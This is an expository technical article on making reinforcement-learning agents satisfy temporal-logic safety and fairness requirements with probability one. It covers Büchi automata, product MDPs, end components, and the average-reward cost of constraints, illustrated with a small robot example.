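# Making reinforcement-learning agents satisfy safety and fairness specifications with probability one, and what it costs in average reward

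## Requirements on endless behaviour and what "with probability one" means

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward alone is often an awkward way to state what the agent must do. For example, the owner of a robot that earns money by working may also insist that it never enter a hazardous area and that it keep returning to an inspection point for as long as it runs. An endless run of the robot either meets these demands or fails them, so they are not amounts to trade against the money. Formal verification, the field of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits, has an exact language for such demands, and over the past decade or so researchers have begun to use it to instruct learning agents. They study how an agent can learn to meet such a requirement with probability one, and how much reward it gives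 up by doing so.

### States, runs and policies

The usual model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached the current state. Each state also has labels, such as "hazard" or "inspection point", that requirements can refer to. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions in which every step has non-zero probability, although the run as a whole may have probability zero.

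The running example is a small MDP with three states, W (work), I (inspection) and H (hazard), and deterministic transitions.

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in W | 1 |
| Stay in I | 0 |
| Stay in H | 3 |
| Move between W and I, either way | 0 |
| Move between W and H, either way | 0 |

The agent cannot move directly between I and H. The requirement is "never visit H, and visit I infinitely often". Robot planners often face tasks like this. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must patrol one place and keep visiting its charging station. An agent that maximised only reward would settle in H, which the requirement forbids. The two halves of the requirement reduce average reward by very different amounts.

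A policy (usually called a "strategy" in the verification literature) is a rule that picks the next action, or a probability for each action, from the history so far. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, as in "from W go to I, and from I go to W". A finite-memory policy also keeps a record with a fixed number of possible values. An example is "stay in W for ten steps, then visit I", since the agent only has to count to ten. An infinite-memory policy needs a record that grows without limit. For example, the agent might stay in W for one step before its first visit to I, two before its second and four before its third, doubling each time, so the stays eventually become too long for any counter of fixed size. Avni and colleagues use a policy of this sort. Its visits to I become exponentially rare, but there are still infinitely many of them, so all three example policies meet the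 requirement, provided the agent starts in W.

### Discounted reward and average reward

An endless run usually collects an infinite total, so totals cannot rank policies. Write r_t for the reward at step t and E for the expected value over the runs that a policy can produce. Discounted reward shrinks each reward by a factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, for every step of delay:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

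Average reward is the reward per step in the long run:

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\right]$$

The definition uses the lim inf because the running average of some policies may never settle. For example, if the agent stays in W for one step, in I for two, in W for four, in I for eight, and so on, its average swings forever between about 1/3 and 2/3, and the lim inf is the lower figure. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that every finite MDP has an optimal memoryless policy whose average settles, so the choice between lim inf and an ordinary limit does not change the best achievable value.

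One reason to prefer average reward for an endless task is that discounting favours the early steps. With γ = 0.99, the first 500 steps carry more than 99% of the total weight. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that an agent routing internet packets or cooling a data centre may never see its starting states again, so there is no reason to favour them. They illustrate a second problem with an MDP that offers a single choice, in which left pays +1 at once and right pays +2 after five steps. Suppose both loops take five steps to return to the choice. Right then earns 2/5 per step and left earns 1/5, so right has the better average. Under discounting, right is better only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which requires a γ above roughly 0.84, so the choice of γ can change which behaviour counts as best.

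Setting γ close enough to 1 does fix this. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, recall the standard result that the discounted reward multiplied by (1 − γ) approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1. But how close γ must be depends on the transition probabilities, which a learner does not know, and Naik and colleagues point out that most algorithms for discounted values become unstable as γ nears 1. The bounds guaranteed for discounted methods also typically grow as a power of 1/(1 − γ), so, as Arda and Eryilmaz observe, they diverge as γ approaches 1.

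Learning to maximise average reward also requires assumptions about the structure of the MDP. With discounting, every update pulls the algorithm's estimates towards the right answer. Without it, the algorithm has to rely on that structure. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) assumes that the MDP is communicating, meaning that from every state some policy can reach every other. The best average is then the same wherever the agent starts. The running example is communicating because W connects all its states, but an MDP with a pit that the agent cannot leave is not.

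Another reason to use the average is that it suits the requirements. The rewards from the first billion steps don't affect the long-run average, and the states visited in those steps don't determine whether the agent visits I infinitely often. Kazemi and colleagues chose the average partly for this reason.

### Always and eventually

Linear temporal logic is a notation for requirements on infinite sequences. Let a be some fact that is true or false at each step. Written alone, a means that the fact is true at the first step. Two operators do most of the work:

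- G a ("always a"): a is true at every step.
- F a ("eventually a"): a is true at one step or more.

The operators can be combined, so GF a means that at every step a is true now or will be true later, and a is therefore true infinitely often. FG a means that a is always true from some step onwards. A sequence that alternates between a and not-a forever satisfies GF a but not FG a. In this notation the running requirement is "G not-H, and GF I". Every formula of the logic is omega-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the sequences that satisfy it.

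### Safety, liveness and what a finite beginning can change

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions of the two basic classes, safety and liveness. A specification is a safety specification if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness specification if every finite beginning can be continued in a way that meets the requirement. Informally, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens.

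Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, classifies requirements by a different test, which is whether a sequence that satisfies them still does so after a finite beginning is added or removed. An absolute liveness specification can be satisfied by some sequence, and adding any finite beginning to a satisfying sequence gives another satisfying sequence. A specification is stable if removing any finite beginning from a satisfying sequence leaves a sequence that also satisfies it. A fairness specification has both properties, so adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a sequence satisfies it. The term "fairness" comes from the study of concurrent programs, where a fair scheduler keeps giving each process a turn, and doesn't refer to the equal treatment of people.

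| Formula | Safety | Liveness | Absolute liveness | Stable | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G a | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| F a | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| GF a | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| FG a | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a or F b | no | yes | no | no | no |

G a is not a liveness specification, because a single step without a violates it permanently. It is stable, because a sequence in which a always holds still satisfies it after the start is cut off. F a is a liveness specification, because an a can still follow any finite sequence without one. It is not stable, because if a occurs only at the first step, cutting that step makes the sequence violate F a. GF a and FG a do not depend on any finite part of the sequence, so they pass both of Sistla's tests, liveness and stability. The definition therefore counts FG a, "from some point on, always a", as a fairness specification,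 though that may seem an odd name for it.

The last row comes from Kazemi and colleagues, who use it to separate liveness from absolute liveness. The formula "a or F b" is a liveness specification because any finite beginning can continue with a b. A sequence with a at the first step and neither a nor b afterwards satisfies the formula. Adding a blank step in front makes the formula fail because a is no longer at the first step. Removing the first step also makes it fail.

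Sistla also proves that, apart from the trivial requirement that every sequence satisfies, a requirement is stable exactly when its negation is absolute liveness. For example, G a is stable, and its negation, F not-a, is absolute liveness. The negation of GF a is FG not-a, and both are fairness specifications.

Absolute liveness is a convenient class for learning, but it excludes some properties that engineers want. Alpern and Schneider considered it as a definition of liveness and rejected it for that reason. Their counterexample is guaranteed service, "every request eventually gets a response". A sequence with no requests and no responses satisfies this property, but adding a single request at the front violates it, because that request is never answered.

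The running requirement also falls outside the class. "Never H" is a safety specification and "I infinitely often" is a fairness specification, but their conjunction is neither. An agent that stays in W forever violates the conjunction, yet after any finite number of steps it could still go on to satisfy it, so the conjunction is not a safety specification. No later behaviour can make up for entering H, so it is not a liveness specification either, and therefore not an absolute liveness specification, though it is stable. Mixtures like this are normal, because Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement is the intersection of a safety specification and a liveness specification.

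Kazemi and colleagues convert any satisfiable requirement into an absolute liveness requirement by asking only that it hold from some step on. For the running example this gives "H only finitely often, and I infinitely often". The agent may then enter the hazard a hundred times, as long as it eventually stops. That may be acceptable if the hazard only delays the robot slightly, but if it destroys the robot, the weaker requirement defeats the purpose of the safety half.

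As Sistla notes, an observer can in principle monitor an execution for violations of a safety specification, but not of a liveness specification. A monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the robot enters H, but even a million steps without a visit to I don't establish a violation, because the robot may still visit I later.

### Three strengths of guarantee

If a fair coin is tossed forever, the chance that the first k tosses all come up tails is 1/2^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so heads comes up at some point with probability one. An endless run of tails is still possible, since each toss can come up tails, but it has probability zero, as does every other individual infinite sequence of heads and tails.

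So there are different things one might promise about a requirement, and Chatterjee and Piterman (2018), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, distinguish three:

- On every run ("surely"): the policy can produce no run that violates the requirement.
- With probability one ("almost surely"): violating runs may exist, but the set of them has probability zero.
- With probability arbitrarily close to one ("limit-surely"): for every number below 1, some policy meets the requirement with at least that probability. A higher number may call for a different policy.

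In the running example, the policy that alternates between W and I visits I infinitely often on every run. If the agent instead tosses a coin at each step in W, moving to I on heads and staying on tails, it still visits I infinitely often with probability one, but there is a run on which it never leaves W. The wait for the next visit is also finite with probability one, but it can be arbitrarily long.

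With a coin-tossing policy, the guarantee is weaker because the agent itself acts randomly. More often the randomness comes from the environment. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) describes a network that loses each message with a fixed probability. Resending until the message arrives succeeds with probability one, but no strategy succeeds on every run, because the network could lose every copy. The same would hold in the running example if the move from W to I failed with probability 1/10. Requiring success on every run means treating chance as an adversary that always picks the worst outcome. In a random environment, probability one is usually the strongest guarantee possible for an "infinitely often" requirement.

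A policy that meets a safety specification such as "never H" with probability one meets it on every run. To see why, suppose some run of the policy violates the specification. The violation shows after finitely many steps. Each of those steps has non-zero probability, so the whole sequence does too, and every run that begins with it is also a violation. The policy therefore violates the specification with probability above zero.

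The setting that matters here is a finite MDP with a single omega-regular requirement. Chatterjee and Piterman report that in this setting, if policies can satisfy the requirement with probability arbitrarily close to one, then some policy satisfies it with probability one.

This no longer holds when one requirement must hold on every run and another only with high probability. Suppose an agent tosses a coin until it gets heads but may walk away, and we require it to stop eventually on every run. If it walks away after n tails, it gets heads with probability 1 − 1/2^n, which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. An agent that never walks away gets heads with probability one, but it violates the stopping requirement because it never stops on the run where every toss is tails.

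Combining demands on every run with demands that need only hold with probability one can also require infinite memory. Suppose the agent tosses a coin forever, a green lamp lights on every heads, and the agent can light a red lamp by pressing a button. Some lamp must light infinitely often on every run, and red must light only finitely often with probability one. The agent can meet both demands by working in rounds. In round n it tosses until it gets heads or has seen n tails in a row, and in the second case it presses the button. A lamp lights in every round, so the first demand holds on every run, even the all-tails one. The chance of red in round n is 1/2^n, and since these chances have a finite sum, red lights only finitely often with probability one. This policy needs infinite memory because the limit on tails grows without bound, and Chatterjee and Piterman show with an MDP of this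 form that no finite-memory policy meets both demands.

The running example avoids this difficulty. Every run must satisfy "never H", and with probability one a run must visit I infinitely often. Doyen and Guha prove that finite memory is enough for a probability-one requirement of that form, as long as the highest reward is not also required.

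## From a written requirement to a product model, and testing whether probability one is attainable

Before searching for a good policy, it makes sense to check whether any policy meets the requirement with probability one. For finite MDPs, the standard procedure in verification is to translate the requirement into an automaton, run the automaton alongside the environment as a single larger MDP, and search the graph of that MDP. Learning methods use the same automaton and larger MDP, even when the agent does not know the transition probabilities.

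### Büchi automata

A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence of labels, one per step. It has a set of states Q, a starting state q₀ and a transition function δ, where δ(q, ℓ) is the set of states it can move to from q when it reads the label ℓ. Some of its transitions are accepting edges. The automaton accepts a sequence if it can read the sequence in a way that takes accepting edges infinitely often.

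The running requirement, "G not-H, and GF I", needs an automaton with only two states. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses an automaton of the same shape.

| Automaton state | Label it reads | Next automaton state | Accepting edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | W | safe | no |
| safe | I | safe | yes |
| safe | H | trap | no |
| trap | any | trap | no |

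Every visit to I takes the accepting edge. One visit to H sends the automaton to "trap", which has no exit and no accepting edge, so the run can no longer be accepted.

This automaton is deterministic, so each state and label give exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every omega-regular requirement, and the usual counterexample is FG a ("from some point on, always a"). Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy FG a. If it reads a at every step, it must eventually take an accepting edge. Suppose it then reads a single not-a. If only a's followed, the sequence would still satisfy FG a, so more a's must lead to another accepting edge. Repeating this forever, with one not-a after each of these accepting edges, gives a sequence that the automaton accepts even though it contains infinitely many not-a's and therefore violates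 FG a.

### Automata that have to guess

A nondeterministic automaton can have several next states for the same label. It accepts a sequence if at least one way of choosing among them takes accepting edges infinitely often. Kazemi and colleagues give a two-state automaton for FG a. It can stay in its starting state whatever it reads, or jump to a final state, which amounts to guessing that a will hold from then on. In the final state, reading a takes an accepting edge, and reading not-a leaves no available transition.

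The automaton accepts a sequence if some series of guesses is correct, but an agent in an MDP must make those guesses without seeing the labels to come. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example. Their automaton reads a's and b's and must guess each symbol before reading it, and a wrong guess leaves it stuck. It accepts every sequence, because for every sequence some series of guesses is right. But if a fair coin picks the symbols, the chance that the first n guesses are all right is 1/2^n, which tends to zero. A calculation based on this automaton would therefore give a probability of 0, even though every run satisfies the requirement.

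To rule this out, Hahn and colleagues compare two probabilities. The first is the highest probability with which any policy produces a label sequence that the automaton accepts. The second is the highest probability of taking accepting edges infinitely often when the agent must also choose the automaton's transitions as it goes. The second cannot be larger, because the automaton accepts any sequence on which it can take accepting edges infinitely often. An automaton is "good for MDPs" if the two probabilities are equal in every finite MDP. Deterministic automata are always good for MDPs because they give the agent no choice of transitions.

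The automaton for FG a is also good for MDPs, even though it is nondeterministic. In a finite MDP, an agent with a finite-memory policy eventually settles into a set of situations that it never leaves, and it visits each of them infinitely often. Either a holds in all of them, or the run violates FG a. So the agent can wait until it has settled before making the jump, which requires knowledge of the MDP but not of the future.

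Limit-deterministic Büchi automata generalise this pattern. They have an initial part, where guesses are possible, and a deterministic final part that a run cannot leave. All the accepting edges lie in the final part. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) credits the idea to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, who built on work by Vardi. The two wanted to decide whether an MDP satisfies a formula with probability one, and needed an automaton more expressive than a deterministic Büchi automaton but less dependent on the future than a fully nondeterministic one. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, point out that not every limit-deterministic automaton works for all finite MDPs. The usual translations produce suitable ones, however, and every omega-regular requirement has an automaton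 that is good for MDPs.

Another way to avoid guessing is to use a deterministic automaton with a more complicated acceptance rule. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of sets, and it accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. This is awkward for a learner that has to pick a pair in advance. Hahn and colleagues' 2018 paper shows this with a four-cell grid in which the agent must avoid one cell and eventually stay forever in one of two others. The agent can rest, or move and let chance decide between the two neighbouring cells. Moving once and then resting succeeds with probability one. But if both directions are equally likely and the agent commits beforehand to one of the two target cells, its best chance of success is 2/3. A Büchi automaton has only one set of accepting edges, so there is no pair to choose.

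Automata that are equally good for verification can differ in how easy they are to learn with. A verification algorithm finds the right guess easily by working backwards from the accepting edges, while a learner has to find it by trial and error. In their 2019 paper, Hahn and colleagues therefore want automata that offer few choices, give the agent few chances to choose wrongly and let it correct mistakes. The standard limit-deterministic construction can offer exponentially many choices at the jump. Their "slim" automata never offer more than two. These automata are good for MDPs, though they are usually not limit-deterministic.

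### The product MDP

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Each of its states is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. In each step the agent picks an environment action a and, if the automaton has a choice, the next automaton state q′. Write T(s, a)(s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and L(s) for the label of s. The product's transition probabilities are then

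$$T^{\times}\big((s,q),(a,q')\big)\big((s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a)(s') & \text{if } q'\in\delta(q,L(s)),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A product transition is accepting if its automaton part is an accepting edge. Kazemi and colleagues use this definition, in which the automaton reads the label of the state the agent is leaving. Some papers label transitions instead, which allows requirements to mention actions too.

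For the running example, the product has three environment states times two automaton states, so six states in all:

| Product state | Action | Next product state | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (W, safe) | stay | (W, safe) | no |
| (W, safe) | move to I | (I, safe) | no |
| (W, safe) | move to H | (H, safe) | no |
| (I, safe) | stay | (I, safe) | yes |
| (I, safe) | move to W | (W, safe) | yes |
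| (H, safe) | stay | (H, trap) | no |
| (H, safe) | move to W | (W, trap) | no |
| any trap state | any | a trap state | no |

In the state (H, safe), the agent has arrived in H, but the automaton is still in "safe" because it has not yet read H's label. The automaton moves to "trap" at the next step, whatever the agent does.

The product turns a requirement about a whole history into one about the current state. A memoryless policy on the product is a finite-memory policy in the environment, with the automaton state as its memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road, the car can stay or drive to the station, and the right action depends on whether it has already been there. A deterministic memoryless policy in the environment cannot base its action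 on past visits. The automaton counts the visits as "none", "one" or "more than one", so a policy on the product can go to the station if the count is "none" and stay away if it is "one".

### End components

An end component is a set of product states together with some of the actions available in each. No random outcome of these actions can lead outside the set, and the agent can get from any state in the set to any other using only these actions. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting edge, and maximal if no larger end component contains it.

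The running example has two maximal end components. The accepting one consists of (W, safe) and (I, safe), with the actions of staying put and moving between them. The other consists of the three trap states with all their actions and is not accepting. The state (H, safe) belongs to neither because the agent can't return to it.

The maximum probability of satisfying the requirement equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component, provided the automaton is good for MDPs. This follows from a theorem by de Alfaro (1997).

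First, suppose the agent is already in an accepting end component and chooses each of the component's actions with non-zero probability. From every state there is a path to an accepting edge inside the component. Since the component is finite, there are a number of steps m and a probability ε > 0 such that, from any state in it, the agent takes an accepting edge within m steps with probability at least ε. The probability that it takes no accepting edge in km steps is at most (1 − ε)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. The agent therefore takes an accepting edge with probability one, and since it is then still in the component, it does so infinitely often, so reaching the component is enough to satisfy the requirement.

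Reaching an accepting end component is also necessary, except on a set of runs with probability zero. Consider the state-action pairs that a run uses infinitely often. Each time the agent takes such an action, every possible outcome has a fixed non-zero probability, so with probability one each outcome also occurs infinitely often. The recurring states are therefore closed under the random outcomes of the recurring actions. They are also connected, since the run keeps moving between them, so they form an end component with those actions. If the run is accepting, this component contains an accepting edge.

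The random policy above is the simplest to analyse. A deterministic policy also works if it always takes the next action on a shortest path to an accepting edge, because at every state it has some chance of getting closer.

Remaining in an accepting end component is not enough because, as Le and colleagues note, such a component can contain smaller ones that are not accepting. In the running example, (W, safe) with the action "stay" is an end component by itself. An agent that stays there forever remains in the larger accepting component but never visits I.

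Suppose now that the move from W to I takes the agent to I with probability 9/10 and to H with probability 1/10. The states W and I no longer form an end component, since travelling between them risks H. The only accepting end component is (I, safe) with the action "stay". An agent that starts in W reaches it with probability at most 9/10, so that is the agent's best probability of meeting the requirement. An agent that starts in I can stay there and meet the requirement with probability one.

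### The region where probability one is attainable

To find all the states from which probability one is attainable, an algorithm repeatedly deletes states and actions that make failure possible. Chatterjee, Joglekar and Shah (2012), in *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, describe the classical version. In terms of product states and actions it works as follows:

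1. Start with all the product states and all their actions.
2. Find the states from which some path through the remaining actions leads to an accepting edge and takes it.
3. If every remaining state has such a path, stop. The remaining states are the region where probability one is attainable.
4. Otherwise, delete the states without such a path.
5. Delete every action that has a non-zero probability of leading to a deleted state, and every state that has no actions left. Repeat this until there is nothing more to delete, then return to step 2.

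When the algorithm stops, no remaining action leaves the region, and every state in it has a path to an accepting edge. The argument about (1 − ε)^k then shows that the agent can take accepting edges infinitely often with probability one. The deletions also don't rule out any policy that succeeds with probability one. The agent is certain to fail from a state with no path to an accepting edge, so a policy that succeeds with probability one can never take an action that might lead there. The same reasoning applies in every later round.

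In the original running example, the agent can reach an accepting edge from (W, safe) and (I, safe) but not from (H, safe) or the trap states. Step 4 deletes those four states, and step 5 deletes the move from W to H. In the next round, both remaining states can reach an accepting edge, so the algorithm stops. The agent can still stay in W, stay in I, or move between them.

With the unreliable move, the algorithm needs another round. After deleting H, it must also delete the move from W to I, because that move might take the agent to H. Then W has no path to an accepting edge, so the next round deletes W and the move from I to W. Only I and the action "stay" remain.

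The algorithm uses only the support of the transitions, meaning which ones have non-zero probability. The result would be the same if the unreliable move led to H once in a million attempts. Van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, that any non-zero probability can be enough to break a guarantee of probability one. They also give an equivalent test, in which a state is in the region exactly when some policy keeps an accepting edge reachable from every state the policy could visit.

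This makes the test robust to errors in estimated probabilities, an advantage that Chatterjee and colleagues list. But the test can still give a wrong answer if the model is wrong about which transitions are possible. For example, if the engineer's model leaves out the one-in-a-million slip into H, the algorithm will return W and I, and the guarantee will be false.

The computation is fast relative to the size of the product. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, the classical algorithm needs at most about n rounds, each taking time proportional to m. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that if all graphs are equally likely, the chance of needing more than a constant number of rounds is below (3/4)^n. Products from real tasks are not random graphs, but many split into parts that the agent cannot re-enter after leaving, such as the safe and trap states above. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative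 Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) gives an algorithm that uses this structure to run in time proportional to m times the size of the largest strongly connected part, instead of m times n.

### Safety alone

If the requirement is only a safety specification, such as "never enter H", deleting states and actions is enough to enforce it. The designer deletes the unsafe states, then the actions that might lead to them, then any state with no actions left, and repeats until there is nothing left to delete. Every policy in the remaining MDP is safe, and no safe policy is lost, because a safe policy never takes a deleted action. Maximizing reward in this MDP is an ordinary problem with a deterministic memoryless optimum under both discounted and average reward. Designers can also use the list of surviving actions as a run-time filter on an agent that is still learning.

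The deletion has to work backwards through the whole graph. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three states. An experimental controller can take a vehicle from its safe starting state to a second state. A rule that looks only one step ahead allows this move because the second state is not itself unsafe, but every action from there leads to the unsafe state. A rule that looks ten steps ahead can fail in the same way if the path to the unsafe state is eleven steps long.

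Deletion requires the designer to know the support of the transitions. Miller and colleagues instead change the rewards so that a standard learning algorithm finds the best safe policy. Their basic result is for a deterministic environment with n states, non-negative rewards of at most r_max and a discount factor γ. They replace the reward in every unsafe state with

$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}.$$

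A safe policy then exists exactly when the best achievable discounted reward is at least zero, and in that case every optimal deterministic memoryless policy is also an optimal safe policy for the original rewards. This works because the penalty outweighs all the ordinary rewards, whose discounted total is at most r_max/(1 − γ). A deterministic memoryless policy that ever enters an unsafe state does so within its first n steps, since after that it only repeats itself, so the first penalty keeps more than a fraction γ^n of its size after discounting. In the running example, with γ = 0.99, the penalty is about −309 per step in H, while the discounted ordinary rewards total at most 300.

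For an environment with random transitions, Miller and colleagues also divide the penalty by the lowest probability of any path of length n. If the smallest transition probability is 1/10 and there are 1,000 states, their general bound gives a penalty larger than 10^1000, far above the double-precision maximum of about 10^308. The theorem shows that a sufficient penalty exists, but in practice a learner will often have to use a smaller one, which the proof doesn't cover. In their training, Miller and colleagues used the maximum episode length (150 or 400 steps) in place of n.

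The formula also applies only to discounted reward. Under average reward, a single penalty of any finite size has no effect, because its contribution per step tends to zero. A designer can instead penalize the product's trap states, which the agent never leaves once it enters them, so that the penalty recurs at every step.

### Why deletion can't enforce fairness

After the algorithm deletes H from the running example, an agent that maximises reward will stay in W forever. It earns 1 per step and never visits I, so it violates the requirement even though it only takes permitted actions.

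No single action causes a violation, because staying in W for one more step is always harmless if the agent goes to I later. If the designer deletes "stay in W", every remaining action has a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0. But the policy that stays in W for ten steps and then visits I meets the requirement and earns 10 units of reward every 12 steps. Keeping the action allows policies that violate the requirement, but deleting it also excludes good policies that meet it.

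A penalty has the same difficulty, because the violation doesn't happen at any one step where the penalty could apply. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* that the safety theorem does not extend to fairness, or even to reaching a target once. With those requirements there may be no optimal policy, because for every policy that meets the requirement, another may also meet it and earn slightly more. They still begin by restricting the MDP to the region where probability one is attainable. Within that region the agent can never make the requirement impossible to meet, but something else must make it take the accepting edges.

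### When the best probability can only be 0 or 1

Kazemi and colleagues note that in a communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other, the highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness specification is either 0 or 1.

Suppose the best probability from the starting state s₀ is above zero. Then some path in the product leads from (s₀, q₀) to an accepting end component, and an agent that follows the path's actions completes it with some probability δ above zero. If a random outcome takes the agent off the path, it returns to s₀, which it can do with probability one because the MDP is finite and communicating. It then resets the automaton to its starting state and tries again. The chance that the first k attempts all fail is at most (1 − δ)^k, so with probability one some attempt succeeds, and the agent then takes accepting edges infinitely often.

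From the start of the successful attempt, the sequence of labels satisfies the requirement. The failed attempts only add a finite prefix, and an absolute liveness specification still holds with that prefix added. The whole run therefore satisfies the requirement, and the maximum probability of satisfying it is 1. The same is true from every other state, because the agent can go to s₀ first.

Neither condition is enough on its own. The example with the unreliable move is communicating, since the agent can return from H to W, but its best probability from W is 9/10 because its requirement includes "never H", and a later success can't make up for a visit to H. In another example, the agent's only action leads with equal probability to the inspection point, where it can stay, or to a pit it can't leave. "Visit I infinitely often" is an absolute liveness specification, but its best probability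 here is 1/2 because the agent gets only one attempt.

### Mistakes that the test won't reveal

The procedure takes the labels, the formula and the model as given, so an answer of "probability one" is reliable only if all three are correct.

Wrong labels are dangerous because labels are the automaton's only input. If H lacks its hazard label, the agent can stay there while the automaton remains in "safe". Random errors are particularly harmful when the guarantee is about infinite runs. Suppose a detector wrongly reports the inspection point once in every thousand steps the robot spends in W. According to the labels, a robot that stays in W forever then "visits I infinitely often" with probability one, even though it never inspects anything. If the detector instead gives false hazard alarms with some small probability at every step, a false alarm is certain eventually, and no policy can satisfy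 "never H" with probability above zero.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) reports that the vast majority of work combining deep reinforcement learning with temporal logic or reward machines doesn't consider errors in the labels. (A reward machine is a finite automaton that assigns rewards according to the history of events.) It also cites experiments by Nodari and Cerutti in which existing reward-machine algorithms proved brittle when labels were noisy. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), Parac, Nodari and colleagues developed a method that records a probability for each event instead of a yes or no and learns the reward machine from these records. It performed about as well as baselines with handcrafted machines. However, their tasks end when the agent reaches a goal or a dead end, so the result doesn't guarantee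 anything about endless runs.

A policy can also meet a requirement vacuously. Suppose the designer writes "after every visit to H, visit I later", expecting this to produce regular inspections. An agent that never enters H satisfies the formula without going to I. The designer can detect this by replacing "visit I later" with something impossible and checking the policy again. If the policy still satisfies the formula, it must be avoiding H. A misspelt label has a similar effect, because "never H" is trivially true if no state carries the label H. Checking that the original environment can produce every label in the formula would catch this mistake.

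The last common mistake is to underestimate the size of the product. An environment with 10,000 states and an automaton with 500 give up to five million product states. Weinhuber and colleagues describe automaton size as a major limit on the approach. In the worst case, translating a temporal logic formula produces an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, and 2^(2^n) exceeds four billion at n = 5. The worst case is not typical, and some useful formulas produce much smaller automata. If φ describes a task that the agent completes in finitely many steps, such as "visit A and then B", Weinhuber and colleagues can translate GF φ, "complete the task again and again", with only single-exponential growth.

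They also shrink automata by converting them into a form that resolves its choices at random. Despite this randomness, the automaton accepts each sequence with probability 0 or 1. The agent no longer has to choose the automaton's transitions, so the product has the same actions as the environment.

When the environment is the larger factor, van der Vegt and colleagues avoid building the whole model by splitting it into components with entrances and exits. For each entrance, they work out which exits the agent can reach without getting stuck where it must fail, and whether it might take an accepting edge on the way. This is enough to decide whether probability one is attainable in the full model. Listing every combination of exits can take exponential time, but their iterative version checks only the combinations it needs and runs in polynomial time.

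## Why rewarding each accepting edge can mislead a learner, and the discounted repairs

A learning agent maximises reward, so the designer has to turn the requirement into rewards. The obvious scheme is to give one unit of reward for every accepting edge. An agent that keeps collecting this reward forever takes accepting edges infinitely often, so it meets the requirement. But the reward also depends on how frequently the agent takes accepting edges, which is irrelevant to the requirement.

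### When the worse policy earns more

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, "quick" and "slow". Quick usually leads to a loop in which every step takes an accepting edge, but it sometimes leads to a trap with no accepting edges. Slow always leads to a ten-step loop whose first step takes an accepting edge.

| Action | Outcome | Probability of meeting the requirement | Average reward |
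|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | fast loop with probability 0.9, trap with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slow | slow loop with probability 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises average reward chooses *quick*, although only *slow* meets the requirement with probability one. Ordinary discounting doesn't help. With γ = 0.99, *quick* has a value of 90 and *slow* about 10.5, and *quick* has the higher value for every γ above roughly 0.1.

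In a 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues gave a similar counterexample, on a grid of four cells, to a proposal by Sadigh and colleagues to derive rewards directly from a Rabin automaton. One action meets the requirement with probability one, but the policy with the best average reward takes a risky action instead whenever the chance of its better outcome exceeds 1/2. The counterexample needs only a deterministic Büchi automaton, so a simpler acceptance rule doesn't remove the problem.

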